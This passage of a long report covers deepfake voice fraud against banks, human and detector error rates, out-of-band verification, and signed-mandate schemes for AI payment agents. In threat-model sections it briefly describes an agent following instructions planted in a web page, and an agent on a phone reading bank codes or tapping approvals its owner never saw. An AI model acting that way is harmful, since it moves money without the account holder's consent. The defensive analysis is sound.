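Challenges also become less effective as voice converters improve. The earlier D-Captcha system used nine against an older converter, but six of them were ineffective against FreeVC. *When Being Wrong Is Right* (2026) describes the same problem with audio CAPTCHAs, the listening puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. Their designers have assumed that machines are worse than people at interpreting audio, which is less safe to assume with newer audio models.

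No later study seems to have repeated the whole experiment on speech, but *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) tested the challenge part on video calls. Six people recorded 108 sessions, some as themselves and some using live face-swapping programs. A detector distinguished real faces from swapped ones with an AUROC of 0.878 when the subjects sat still and 0.988 when it averaged over random gestures such as turning the head.

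However, one gesture, covering part of the face, lowered the score against one program from 0.910 to 0.840, probably because the researchers ran that program with a feature that keeps hands in front of the swapped face. The complete system also rejected 11.1% of genuine sessions. Firc and colleagues advise retesting the gestures as attack tools change, and the same advice applies to a bank's list of spoken challenges.

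The face-swapped sessions also took longer to pass the system's check, by a median of one second per gesture. Response time might help on the telephone too, but a slow line or an older customer who didn't catch the instruction would cause the same delay.

### Whether people and detectors fail on the same clips

Researchers disagree about whether people and detectors make the same mistakes. Müller and colleagues found in 2021 that both struggled with the same kinds of fake speech. Both were only about 50–60% accurate on two advanced speech generators, but caught three easier ones more than 95% of the time. However, one generator that had been trained against a program for spotting fakes was much harder for the detector than for people, perhaps because that training removed the traces a machine would use.

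Warren and colleagues and Mittal and colleagues concluded that people and machines fail differently. Their disagreement with Müller and colleagues comes partly from what each group compared. Müller and colleagues compared average accuracy on each generator. Mittal and colleagues compared average performance on each challenge, and found a correlation of only 0.12 between people and machines across the ten best challenges. Warren and colleagues compared verdicts on individual clips. People and machines can find the same generator hard and still misjudge different clips, so all three findings could be true. A rule for combining their judgements depends on the clip-by-clip comparison.

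Warren's counts are the most useful published evidence on whether detectors and people make the same errors. On 1,700 synthetic clips from ASVspoof 2021, an average of four detectors missed 276, and listeners voting in threes missed 553. Both missed 106 of the same clips, compared with about 90 expected if their errors were independent. On 1,700 genuine clips, the detectors wrongly flagged 483 and the listeners 248. Both flagged 108 of the same clips, compared with about 70 expected by chance. The errors were therefore mostly on different clips, but they overlapped more than chance would predict.

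These counts also show that combining the two can help. With a *β* of 1.9, the cost would be 0.70 for the detectors alone, 0.60 for the listeners alone, and 0.55 for "refuse only if both flag". Here the listeners were about as accurate as the detectors, whereas in the worked example the detector was far better than the person. The listeners also tended to trust, while the detectors tended to flag. But no call centre has three people to vote on a call, and today's detectors are stronger than these.

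In the PITCH results, people and the machine complemented each other less than the raw counts suggest, because people erred more often on answers the machine also got wrong. People were wrong and the machine right in 1,720 answers, and the reverse was true in 726. If people's first answers were right 72.6% of the time, then both were wrong in about 570 of the 8,372 answers. People were therefore wrong on about 44% of the answers the machine got wrong and 24% of those it got right. The estimate seems sound, since it reproduces the reported 79.4% accuracy after advice.

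Some of that overlap is probably due to certain challenges being hard for everybody. In the worked example, the overlap in Warren's data would raise false acceptances under "refuse if either flags" from 1.6% to about 1.9%, and the overlap in PITCH would raise them to about 2.6%.

Han, Mitra and Billah (2024), in *Uncovering Human Traits in Determining Real and Spoofed Audio*, played 30 blind and 30 sighted people 96 clips that a detector had misclassified with high confidence. Sighted listeners identified 84% of the text-to-speech clips and 71% of the deepfakes, while blind listeners identified 91% and 58%. These rates are no worse than people's usual performance, which suggests that people need not be fooled by clips a detector confidently misclassifies. However, both groups recognised less than 65% of the genuine clips, and the detector was an older baseline.

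Their method also exposes a weakness in sending only doubtful cases to a person. Reviewers don't see the cases a detector gets wrong with high confidence, so they would never have seen the clips in Han's study. Müller and Choong propose this arrangement but have not tested it. Their own detector had trouble with language models and was only 84.7% accurate on speech from diffusion models, which build sound by removing noise step by step. A bank could guard against confident errors by also sending a small random sample of the clear cases to a reviewer.

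The 2026 data could settle much of the argument. Müller and Choong released every judgement from their game as *human perception audio deepfake 2026*. Each row names the clip and the generator, and gives the player's verdict and the detector's verdict. An analyst could proceed as follows:

1. Take the synthetic clips from one generator and split them into those the detector caught and those it missed.
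2. Compare how often players accepted the clips in each group. Equal rates would mean that the errors are independent for that generator.
3. Repeat for the other generators, and average the results according to which generators criminals are likely to use.
4. Do the same for genuine clips, grouped by the collection they came from.

Separating the generators matters because a few difficult ones would otherwise produce an overlap by themselves. In the first hundred rows of the file, the detector missed seven synthetic clips and caught 68. Players accepted four of the seven it missed and about 40% of those it caught. Seven clips are too few to support a conclusion, and four of the seven came from versions of one generator, Llasa.

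The full file should contain roughly a thousand judgements of synthetic clips that the detector missed, enough to show a difference of several points. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis yet. But the file records the detector's verdict and not its score, so nobody could use it to test sending the doubtful clips to a person.

### Following bad advice

When the detector advises and the clerk decides, the result depends on which advice changes the clerk's mind. In the PITCH experiment, when people were wrong and the detector was right, they switched to the right answer 45.4% of the time. When they were right and the detector was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer 29.8% of the time. Overall, the advice corrected 781 answers and spoiled 216, a net gain of about 7 points.

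That experiment used equal numbers of real and fake clips, but a bank gets far more real calls than fake ones. Suppose a clerk trusts every caller the detector doesn't flag, and follows its flags at the rates found in PITCH. In the earlier example of 100,000 calls with 100 spoofs, the clerk would stop 43 of the 94 spoofs the detector flags and wrongly refuse about 1,640 of the 5,500 genuine callers it flags.

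Real clerks might soon heed flags less than that, because nearly all the flags would be wrong. Warren and colleagues warn that staff who get too many warnings start to ignore them. If the detector gets a few important calls wrong, staff may ignore those too.

Mittal and colleagues also asked people how confident they were. When the machine's verdict matched a person's, that person's confidence rose by 8 or 9 points, whether the verdict was right or wrong. A clerk who hears nothing odd in a cloned voice will therefore feel surer that it is real if the machine also passes it. People corrected their mistakes about as often when they saw a reason for the machine's verdict (42.4%) as when they did not (43.0%).

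Work outside speech gives a similar picture:

- In four experiments described in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted how much they relied on an adviser only when somebody told them the right answers. Without that, a model that had been wrong on every earlier question was as persuasive as one that had always been right.
- *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* covers fake news written by AI. People trusted ChatGPT's verdicts more than other people's, and relying on advice mainly helped when the advice was good. In a repeat in 2025, participants relied more on linguistic experts.
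- The best-known study on video is by Groh and colleagues, published in 2022, with 15,016 participants. As Müller and colleagues summarise it, people and the detector were about equally accurate but fell for different features. Seeing the detector's prediction improved people's accuracy overall, and lowered it when the prediction was wrong.

The first result is the most worrying for call centres, where clerks rarely get such feedback. An institution can supply some of it by telling clerks about confirmed frauds on their own calls and by placing test calls whose correct answers it knows. It can also ask clerks to record their own view before they see the detector's output, as the PITCH participants did. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the clerk's judgement adds anything to the detector's output.

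How the system should present its verdict is less clear. Mittal and colleagues recommend two labels, one for probable fakes and one for near-certain ones. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), a study of fake video with sound, lists displays of probability and uncertainty among the things researchers still need to test.

### When a team beats its better member

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, with the losses in decision-making tasks. It tended to gain when the person was stronger and to lose when the AI was. The results on speech fit this pattern. In the PITCH experiment the machine was stronger and adding people's judgement made the results worse, whereas in Warren's data the two were about equal and one of the combinations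 did best.

Whether people or machines judge better may depend on the setting. *Human-AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 detectors. On ordinary videos filmed with mobile phones, people scored 0.784 and the detectors 0.537, which is close to chance. People tended to miss good fakes, while the detectors tended to flag real videos. Combining their judgements reduced the number of confident mistakes. *Deepfake detection* (2020) had already found that algorithms struggled with fake videos that people spotted easily.

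Speech detectors may also lose much of their accuracy on real telephone lines, as the contest results on unfamiliar recordings suggest. A bank whose detector is 94.5% accurate in a listening game can't assume that it will still be more accurate than the bank's clerks on real calls. But the clerks would hear the same noisy line, and nobody has measured whose accuracy would drop more. The bank would have to test both on the same recordings before choosing a rule, and repeat the test when either changes.

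### What a person adds besides accuracy

There is a case for keeping a person in the process even if a detector alone would make fewer mistakes.

Accountability is one reason to have a person make the final decision. If a bank freezes somebody's savings or sends them to a thief, someone should be able to explain the decision and answer for it, and a customer would learn very little from a likelihood ratio. But giving a clerk the final decision provides this accountability only if the clerk is free to overrule the detector. If the bank disciplines clerks for overruling the detector on a fraud but never for turning away an honest customer, they will learn to follow the detector, and will then take the blame without exercising any judgement.

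Refused customers also need a way to appeal. A detector tends to repeat its mistakes, so a man who has lost his speech and calls using a synthetic copy of his own voice may fail the check every time, and running the recording through the same program again won't help. He needs someone with the authority to confirm his identity another way and put a note on the account so that he doesn't have to repeat this on later calls. The reviewer should see the caller's request and evidence before seeing the detector's score.

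The strongest reason to involve a clerk is that a clerk can ask why the customer wants to move the money today, who suggested it, and whether anybody has told them to keep it quiet. The detector has only the sound of the call. Asking questions can uncover a fraud that no voice check could find, in which a criminal has deceived the real account holder into making the call. It can also catch a relative who is posing as the customer and knows the security answers but not the reason for last week's payment.

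Asking the caller questions also changes how the two verdicts should be combined. A clerk who listens for flaws in the sound uses much the same evidence as the detector, so the two are likely to be fooled together more often than chance would suggest. A clerk who judges whether the request makes sense uses different evidence, and a better speech generator does not make the caller's story more plausible. The two verdicts should then be closer to independent, which makes the second opinion more useful. Criminals can prepare answers, though, so a plausible story should count for little when the sum is large.

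## Checks that do not depend on how a voice sounds

Detectors, and clerks who weigh a caller's voice or story, can judge only what the caller sends them. A separate-channel check requires confirmation over a route that the person or agent making the request does not control, such as a call to the phone number on file.

### Why an unrelated check adds more

In the earlier worked example, the detector missed 5.5% of clones, and adding a listener cut that to 1.6% if the two made errors independently. If the bank replaced the listener with a call to the registered number, and 1 criminal in 50 had taken over that number, 0.11% of clones would succeed.

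The difference grows as speech generators improve. If a new generator gets 11% of clones past the detector and 50% past the listener, 5.5% get past both, more than three times as many as before. If a callback replaces the listener, 0.22% get past both checks, because a better voice doesn't help an attacker take over a phone number.

The 1 in 50 is invented, and it assumes that the account's history contains no fraudulent changes. A criminal who used the clone last week to change the registered number will pass the callback every time, which puts the figure back at 5.5%.

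### Seven checks

**Calling back.** The clerk ends the call and dials the number on file, never one that the caller offers. A criminal can defeat this by persuading the phone company to move the number to another SIM card. In *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organisations to look for a recent change of SIM, handset or phone company before they send a security code to a number, and the same precaution makes sense before a callback. Pindrop's estimate implies a staff cost of about $1 a minute, so a three-minute callback costs about $3. In the earlier large-transfer example, fraud costs an average of $200 per request, so the callback pays for itself if it stops 2% of the frauds. For a balance enquiry, where the average loss was 2.5 cents, a callback would cost more than it could save.

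Callbacks also teach customers to trust incoming calls, which criminals can fake. In *Is it really your bank calling?*, the British consumer organisation Which? faked the numbers of 14 account providers in calls to a test phone. The phone network blocked most of the calls, but at least one number each from HSBC, Lloyds, Santander, TSB, Nationwide and Virgin Money got through. A bank can reduce this risk by giving the customer a reference on the callback and letting them quote it when they ring the number on their card.

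**Approval in the app.** The institution sends the amount and the payee to its app on the account holder's phone. If she agrees, the app signs those details with a key stored on the phone. The signature is valid only for that payment, so a criminal who changes the payee or the amount needs a new approval. Each approval costs almost nothing, but a thief who has the unlocked phone may be able to approve a payment, and a customer who has been deceived will approve it herself.

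Customers also approve requests just to stop the prompts, so attackers send them repeatedly. NIST therefore no longer accepts logins where the user only compares two codes and presses "approve". The user must instead transfer a code from one channel to the other within ten minutes.

Some customers will not or cannot use an app. The New Zealand Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank's authentication change did not discriminate against older customers* (2025) describes a man's complaint that his wife's bank had made app approval compulsory. The ombudsman found no discrimination because the change applied to everyone. A bank that makes the same change still has to serve customers who will not or cannot use the app.

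A passkey is a secret key that the customer's device stores and never sends to the bank. At login, the bank's website sends a random number, the customer unlocks the device with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the number. The signature works only for the website that holds the matching public key, so a fake site that relays the request gets nothing it can use. NIST counts this as resistant to phishing, unlike any code that a person types. Some passkeys sync to the owner's other devices through a cloud account, which makes that account a target. The weakest point is usually recovery, since a call centre that resets a passkey for a convincing voice is again relying on voice to identify the customer. Passkeys are cheap and suit everyday logins, but signing in does not show that the customer agreed to a particular payment.

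**One-time codes.** The institution texts a short number, and the customer types it in or reads it out. A criminal can take over the phone number, or ring the customer, pose as the bank and ask for the code. NIST classes codes sent over the telephone network as "restricted". Organisations that use them must offer an alternative, explain the risk to users and plan for when the method is no longer acceptable. NIST also forbids sending login codes by email. Texts cost only a few cents each, so codes are tolerable for low-value payments, but they are poor protection when someone asks to change the phone number on an account.

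**Knowledge questions.** The clerk asks the caller for a birthplace or a recent payment. Relatives know many of the answers, and data thieves sell others. A criminal who heard a balance on one call can use it to answer a question on the next, as the ring in Pindrop's report might have done. An AI agent can also answer if the account holder has given it her documents. The questions take staff time on every call and are suitable only for the lowest-risk actions.

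Checks that do not depend on how a voice sounds are often the fallback when a voice check fails. Bank of Scotland uses security questions if its voice check fails because of background noise or a hoarse throat. A criminal who has the answers but no voice clone can fail the voice check on purpose and answer the questions instead, so the account is only as safe as the easier of the two checks.

**Carrier attestation.** In the US, phone companies sign the numbers of calls that start on their networks, under a scheme called STIR/SHAKEN. The highest grade means the company knows the customer and knows the customer is allowed to use the number. Lower grades mean it knows only the customer, or only where the call entered its network. Older equipment along the route can lose the signature. Goldstein and Sattar report that network-level identity now reaches nearly all UK subscribers. Signing takes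 no effort from the caller and exposes faked numbers, but it does not identify who is holding the phone. An honest agent that calls through an online service may show the service's number instead of its owner's.

The customer can visit a branch in person with identity documents. Forged documents can defeat this check, and so can a fraudster who deceives the customer into going. The visit takes the customer an hour or more and is impossible for somebody who is ill or abroad. It makes most sense for a customer who has lost both phone and number and needs to start again.

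Applied to the earlier ranking of actions, the checks fit roughly as follows:

| Action | Check that fits |
|---|---|
| Reading a balance | Passkey login, or on the telephone a signed number and a question |
| Paying a known payee | Passkey login, or a one-time code for small sums |
| Adding a payee | Approval in the app that names the payee |
| Changing the registered number | Approval in the app or a call to the old number, and a branch visit if the customer has lost both |
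| Large irrevocable transfer | Approval in the app for that amount and payee, then a callback with questions about the reason |

### The Arup fraud

All of these checks can fail if they reach the wrong person. In January 2024, somebody posing as the UK-based chief financial officer of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent messages and an email to an employee in its Hong Kong office, proposing a confidential transaction. According to *Deep sham* (Chen and Hu, 2024), the employee had doubts, but they faded when he joined a video conference and saw what appeared to be the finance chief and several colleagues, all of whom were fake.

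Police believe the fraudsters made the video beforehand from public clips. *LCQ9*, a written answer from the Hong Kong government to a legislator, explains that nobody on the call interacted with the employee. According to The Standard, the "CFO" spent most of the meeting giving instructions and ended it in a hurry. More instructions followed by instant message. The employee made 15 transfers to five local accounts, totaling HK$200 million ($25.6 million), and Fortune (2024) reports that he discovered the fraud only when he checked with head office. This was a week after the first contact.

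The best time to stop the fraud was before the meeting, when the employee still had doubts. He looked for confirmation but accepted it from the people he doubted. If he had instead called the finance chief on the number in Arup's own directory, he would have ended the fraud before any money moved.

Asking any of the "colleagues" a direct question during the meeting would have exposed a recording. But the question goes through the same channel as the meeting, and software that swaps faces live could pass this check, much as newer voice converters pass some spoken challenges.

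A check on the payments had to reach the person the fraudsters were impersonating. After the meeting, the payment system could have required a second approval from the finance chief in the UK, who would have seen a payment he had never ordered and refused it. Sending the same approval to the employee would have been useless because he believed the payments were genuine. He would have answered a callback from the bank, signed in with his passkey and approved each amount in the app.

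A call to head office after the first transfer would still have saved most of the money. If the 15 transfers were equal, at about $1.7 million each, it would have saved nearly $24 million. The call needed no new technology. Nobody had broken into Arup's systems, and its chief information officer, Rob Greig, described the crime as "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud*.

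Checking a request through more channels doesn't help if the fraudsters choose all of them. In February 2026, the then chairman of Fideuram, an Italian private bank, received a WhatsApp message from somebody posing as the chief executive of its parent, Intesa Sanpaolo. The message asked for urgent transfers. A phone call followed in the cloned voice of a lawyer the chairman knew personally, and then emails, apparently from the lawyer's firm, gave the account details. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram sembra uscita da un film* (2026), which follows an investigation by the newspaper *Corriere della Sera*, reports a loss of about €95 million, of which €36 million is still missing.

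According to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), the finance director made the payments on the chairman's instruction. Two people were therefore involved, but the finance director's only evidence was the chairman's belief that the request was genuine. Internal controls raised the alarm afterwards, and a Chinese bank then blocked and returned more than €40 million. IFEC (2025), Hong Kong's investor-education body, repeats police advice to verify transfers through multiple channels. At Fideuram there were three channels, but one call to the parent bank's chief executive on a known number would have been a better check than all three together.

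### Whether to keep the voice check

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which cover people who log in to US government systems over networks, prohibit voice as a login factor without exception: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used."

NIST allows fingerprints and faces, but only together with a physical device such as a phone. Such a system may accept at most 1 impostor in 10,000 and should refuse fewer than 5% of genuine users. The ASVspoof 5 organisers' speaker verification system had an equal error rate of about 5% against impostors who did not use cloned voices. It therefore accepted about 500 times as many impostors as NIST allows, although many of its recordings had gone through telephone-style compression.

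The guidelines don't bind banks, and the advice from financial authorities is more general:

- In the US, the Dallas Fed, one of the regional banks of the Federal Reserve, told bankers in September 2026 to match new AI tools with controls, testing and accountability. It describes login with two or more credentials as a layered defence. The FBI has urged businesses to strengthen their verification steps, according to U.S. Bank.
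- In the UK, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' complaints but doesn't write the rules, considered a complaint about voice recognition at Halifax. It held that the design of a bank's security is primarily a matter for the bank's commercial judgement.
- In Hong Kong, IFEC tells the public to call the person concerned directly before acting on a request for money. It also suggests agreeing a secret code word in advance.

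British banks have largely kept their voice checks. Halifax and Bank of Scotland, both part of Lloyds Banking Group, use them, as does first direct. Santander pairs the voice with the caller's registered phone number (FF News, *Santander makes telephone banking more convenient than ever*). Biometric Update reported in 2024 that Bank of Ireland was adopting voice checks.

The companies that sell voice biometrics have been quicker to leave. Amazon and Google have quit the market, according to CX Today's *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating*. In the same article, the consultant Matt Smallman says Microsoft has not officially sold its older product since July 2024. But Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* announcement describes a new voice check that clients can combine with one-time passwords and knowledge questions.

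A cloned voice can pass a bank's voice check, as journalists have shown. Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account* describes how Joseph Cox got into his Lloyds account in 2023 with a clone made from five minutes of his recorded speech. A BBC reporter later did the same at Santander and Halifax, according to *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*. Santander's system had first recognised the reporter's registered number, so a criminal would also have had to fake that number or steal the phone. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2025 that accepting a voiceprint as authentication was "a crazy thing to still be doing". Senapati quotes him in *From Voice to Device Biometrics*, on the blog of a company that sells authentication to banks.

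It is still reasonable to keep the voice as one signal among several. Nearly all the fraud in Pindrop's 2024 figures came from human voices, and a voice check stops most people who ring up and claim to be somebody else. A bank that removed it and relied on security questions would make fraud easier for a dishonest relative. Goldstein and Sattar also argue for combining the voice with the caller's behaviour and transaction details.

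A bank should use the voice score only to add checks, never to remove them. A match proves little, since a clone will match. A mismatch is better evidence, but an honest customer with a cold will also produce one, and so will every agent with a stock voice. If the bank answers a mismatch with a $3 callback and 5% of genuine callers fail to match, the cost averages 15 cents a call, which is affordable when the caller is adding a payee but excessive for a balance enquiry. Refusing the caller outright is worse than calling back. One customer complained to the Financial Ombudsman Service that he could not pass first direct's voice check and that the bank had offered him no alternative. NIST requires a non-biometric alternative in every case.

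### When the agent has the phone

Most separate-channel checks assume that a message to the account holder's phone will reach the account holder, an assumption that fails when an agent runs on the phone and can read its screen. Suppose a woman's agent tries to pay a builder £2,000 and the bank texts her a code. The agent reads the text, types in the code and completes the payment. It needs no bad motive, since entering the code is just another step in the task. The bank records the payment as properly confirmed, although she never saw the message.

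NIST's definition treats a second channel as separate even when both channels end on the same device, provided that the device does not leak information between them without the user's participation. An agent that copies a code from the messages app to the bank's website creates such a leak, so the definition does not count the channels as separate.

NIST also asks that users show intent when they log in, by responding explicitly to each request, so that malicious software cannot use the login unnoticed. A camera may catch a face by accident, so the user must also press a physical or on-screen button. That rule made sense when only people tapped screens, but an agent running on the phone could tap "approve" while the camera recognised the woman watching.

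The approval therefore has to need something that the agent cannot supply:

| Approval | Can an agent on the same device complete it? |
|---|---|
| Code by text | Yes, if it can read messages, including copies that appear on a laptop |
| Tap on a prompt in the app | Yes, if it controls the screen |
| PIN typed into the app | Yes, if the account holder has told it the PIN or it has seen her type it |
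| Face and an on-screen tap | Possibly, while she is looking at the phone |
| Fingerprint for this payment, checked by the phone's own hardware | No, unless the phone accepts a passcode instead and the agent knows it |
| Button on a separate security key | No |
| Callback | Only if the agent answers her calls |

A fingerprint check is probably the best choice for most customers, because they already have the sensor and need no second device. It proves that the customer touched the phone, but not that they read the request, so the wording on the screen and how often the customer is interrupted still matter.

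The passcode fallback is a weakness, and phone thieves have already exploited a similar one. After robbers broke into victims' phones and emptied their accounts, JPMorgan Chase added an optional login step beyond the phone's biometrics in September 2025. American Banker's *Chase adds login step to fight Face ID spoofing, AI deepfakes* reports that 75% of new biometric users and more than half of existing ones turned it on. A thief with the phone and passcode has much the same access as an agent with full control of the device, so a step that stops the thief may also stop the agent, provided that the step's secret isn't stored on the phone.

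Banks also run fewer checks on devices they recognise. Which? found that Lloyds and TSB let customers "trust" a device to skip extra login checks, and that some other providers trust devices without asking. An agent using a trusted device skips those checks too. That may be acceptable for reading balances, but a bank should check again before money moves or the registered number changes.

An agent that runs on a company's servers usually can't see the owner's phone, so a text from the bank may still reach the owner rather than the agent. But the bank often can't tell where an agent is running, and the owner may have connected her messages to it. For high-stakes actions, it is safer to assume that anything the bank sends to the device can reach the agent. A callback has the same weakness if the phone has an assistant that answers calls. A clerk who hears a fluent voice agree to a transfer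 may be listening to the agent that requested it.

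## Agents that pay and act online

Most of the outside agents that Axios described in October 2026 had logged in to customers' bank accounts with the customers' own usernames and passwords. This arrangement is the easiest to set up, but it gives the bank almost no information. Better arrangements give the agent its own identity, a narrow permission and a signed record of that permission. The bank also enforces limits regardless of what the agent does.

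### An agent with its owner's password

Suppose a bank's log shows that a customer signed in from her usual phone, added a payee and sent it £640. The log entry would be the same whether she did this herself, her agent did it at her request, the agent misunderstood her, or the agent followed instructions that a stranger had planted in a web page.

The password also permits far too much. An agent that only needs to pay the water bill can empty the savings account and change the registered phone number. The bank can't block the agent without blocking the customer. She can block it only by changing her password, which also cuts off any other program that uses it. Until she does, the agent's maker may hold a copy that thieves could steal. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) lists credentials, permissions and financial data as the issues behind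 the US banks' restrictions, and sharing a password handles all three badly.

### An identity for the agent

In October 2025, the card network Visa published the Trusted Agent Protocol, a way for agents to identify themselves. It works much like a passkey. The agent signs with a secret key, and the shop checks the signature with the matching public key.

Visa first vets the agent and then gives it a signing key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. When the agent visits a shop's website, it adds a signature to its request. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that the shop's server then assembles a piece of text, the "signature base", from details of the request it received, and uses the agent's public key to test whether the signature fits that text. The test fails if somebody altered one of those details on the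 way or signed with another key. Visa built this on an existing web standard for signing messages, so shops need to change little on their checkout pages. The first version covers only Visa's own network.

A shop that runs this test can block unknown bots while still admitting a customer's assistant. The test does not show whether a customer asked for anything. Thousands of people may use the same approved agent, so the protocol also describes signatures that help the shop recognise the customer and take payment. The agent's signature is still valid when the agent is buying the wrong thing. A thief who copied the secret key would also pass the test until someone noticed the theft and withdrew the key.

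Each payment network also vets agents by its own rules. Electronic Payments International reports that Visa, Mastercard and Ant International, a payments company, have proposed shared principles for enrolling and identifying agents. Each company would still make its own decisions, so an agent that Visa accepts might fail Mastercard's checks.

*Banks need to be at the table*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that identity comes first and everything else depends on it. That is true when the agent has broad powers. If an agent can only pay £50 to the water company, the bank doesn't need to know much about the agent. Even perfect identification doesn't limit how much money an agent can lose.

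### Permission the customer can narrow and withdraw

Companies solved part of this problem years ago. Chris Ward of Truist told American Banker's June panel that the software large companies use to manage their cash can make payments over a direct link to the bank, within set limits and with a log of its actions. The software uses its own credential rather than signing in as the finance director. Ward expects consumers' agents to need similar permissions, with limits set by the bank.

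Mastercard's *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* describes "agentic tokens", credentials that protect the card data and allow controls on each transaction. A token might work only for groceries, for less than £100 and until Friday. A thief could use it only within those limits, and the customer could cancel it without cancelling her card.

Robinhood's agent accounts show how much an institution can do without understanding the agent. American Banker reports that the customer puts money for the agent in a separate account, sets hard spending limits and can shut the agent off with one tap. Under the company's terms, the user assumes "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent".

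The separate account provides most of the protection. If a customer with $40,000 in shares moves $500 into the agent's account, and the agent can't borrow, she can lose at most $500. The off switch helps only when she notices a problem. If she checks the account once a day, an agent that trades every minute can use up its limit before she turns it off. None of these measures makes the trades good, so an agent can lose the $500 while following every rule.

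Meena Athinathan of Cognizant praised Robinhood's measures, but said regulators still had to agree on who is responsible for an agent's failures and for any fraud it makes possible. Until regulators set rules, she urged banks to route agents through a controlled "choke point". A bank that does this can apply its limits to agents there and shut off their access without blocking its customers.

### What the customer signs

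A permission that exists only in an agent's settings is hard to prove after a dispute starts, so the newer payment schemes have the customer sign a mandate. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is the most detailed public design for such a mandate, and its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies who signs what.

AP2 has two mandates. The checkout mandate records what the customer is buying, and the shop checks it. The payment mandate records how she pays, and her bank or digital wallet checks it, as does the card network if there is one. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which fits these records into a wider shopping protocol, says the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds.

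If the customer is present, she sees the finished basket and signs for it. The specification concedes that an ordinary online checkout can often do the same job. The design is more useful when she is away. Suppose she wants two concert tickets that go on sale on Friday:

1. On Monday, the agent drafts "open" mandates with her conditions: two tickets to this concert, at most £120, paid with her debit card, valid until Friday night. They contain the agent's public key, so that another program can't use them.
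2. A screen that no AI model controls shows her the conditions, and she signs them.
3. On Friday, the agent fills a basket costing £112, and the shop signs a record of the basket.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that basket. Each contains a hash of the shop's record, which is a short code computed from the contents. Changing the price by a penny would change the code.
5. Her bank checks her signature on the conditions, the agent's signature on the payment, and whether the payment meets the conditions. If everything fits, it releases a payment credential.
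6. The shop checks that the hash matches the basket it signed and that the basket meets her conditions. Its payment processor checks that the credential is for this purchase.
7. The shop and the processor return receipts that say whether they accepted or refused.

The agent shows each party only the conditions that party needs to check. AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so ordinary code has to do all the checks, even at a shop or bank that uses AI models for other tasks.

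To stop an agent from buying twice on one permission, the rules forbid it from presenting an open mandate again unless it has received a refusal for the previous attempt. But this works only if the agent obeys. Two shops that each received a valid mandate for £112 would not know about each other. The bank sees both payments, so it should keep count and refuse the second.

AP2 also lets the checking party rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the customer's own key. The signature then shows that the provider vouches for her consent, which is weaker evidence than a signature made on her phone.

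### What the schemes leave open

Mastercard's equivalent record is called Verifiable Intent. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) announced it in March as a joint development with Google and said Mastercard would build it into Agent Pay, its existing scheme for purchases by agents. The record identifies the cardholder who authorised the agent and contains her instructions and the exchanges between the agent and the shop that led to the purchase. If she is not present for the purchase, the shop can use the record to decide whether to ask her for further confirmation.

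Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, says AP2 standardises how the parties define and pass on the customer's consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises the evidence of that consent. Google and Mastercard have contributed the two specifications to the alliance, so AP2 and Verifiable Intent may become parts of one standard.

| Scheme | What is signed, and by whom | Who checks it | What stays open |
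|---|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent signs its request to the shop | The shop | Whether the customer wanted this purchase |
| Google's AP2 | The customer signs the purchase, or signs conditions under which the agent signs it; the shop signs the basket | The shop, the bank or wallet, the card network and the payment processor | Whether the conditions say what the customer meant |
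| Mastercard's Agent Pay with Verifiable Intent | The customer's key, often held on her device, ties her to her instructions and limits | The shop, the card network and the bank that issued the card | Whether the instructions say what the customer meant |

Signatures can answer three of Athinathan's four questions reasonably well, those about the right human, the right agent and permission. None of the schemes can settle the fourth, which is whether the customer meant the agent to do what it did. In the earlier case of the two Birminghams, the ticket to Alabama would satisfy a signed mandate for a "Birmingham" flight at up to £500. Under AP2, the agent drafts the mandate after working out what the user wants, a step the specification leaves out of its scope. The customer can catch a misunderstanding only by reading the draft before signing it.

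The schemes cover purchases, but not changes of address or transfers between a customer's own accounts. A bank could still use the same approach. For example, a customer would sign a statement that her agent may read balances and pay five named companies, and the bank would check every request against it.

So far, most schemes for agent payments exist as specifications or trials. Banks have completed controlled live purchases in which an agent used passkeys for authentication, according to Mastercard's *Europe is building the foundations for trusted agentic commerce*. Purchases arranged in advance by everyone involved don't test how well a scheme would resist criminals. ING's *AI can now shop for you if you let it* describes an agent that chose and paid for tickets, but adds that such purchases are still assisted. EMVCo, the standards body for card payments, published a draft framework in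 September 2026 and asked for comments by the end of the month, according to Digital Transactions' *EMVCo's Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026).

Electronic Payments International describes networks that want to work together, but payment law is another obstacle. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), published on Bank Underground, a blog by Bank of England staff, raises the problem of applying the law's fixed requirements to unpredictable software. European Union rules generally tie a customer's approval of an online payment to a specific amount and payee, so an open mandate for "up to £120" doesn't meet that requirement. AP2 partly addresses this problem by using predictable code to test the agent's payment.

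### The six banks' warning

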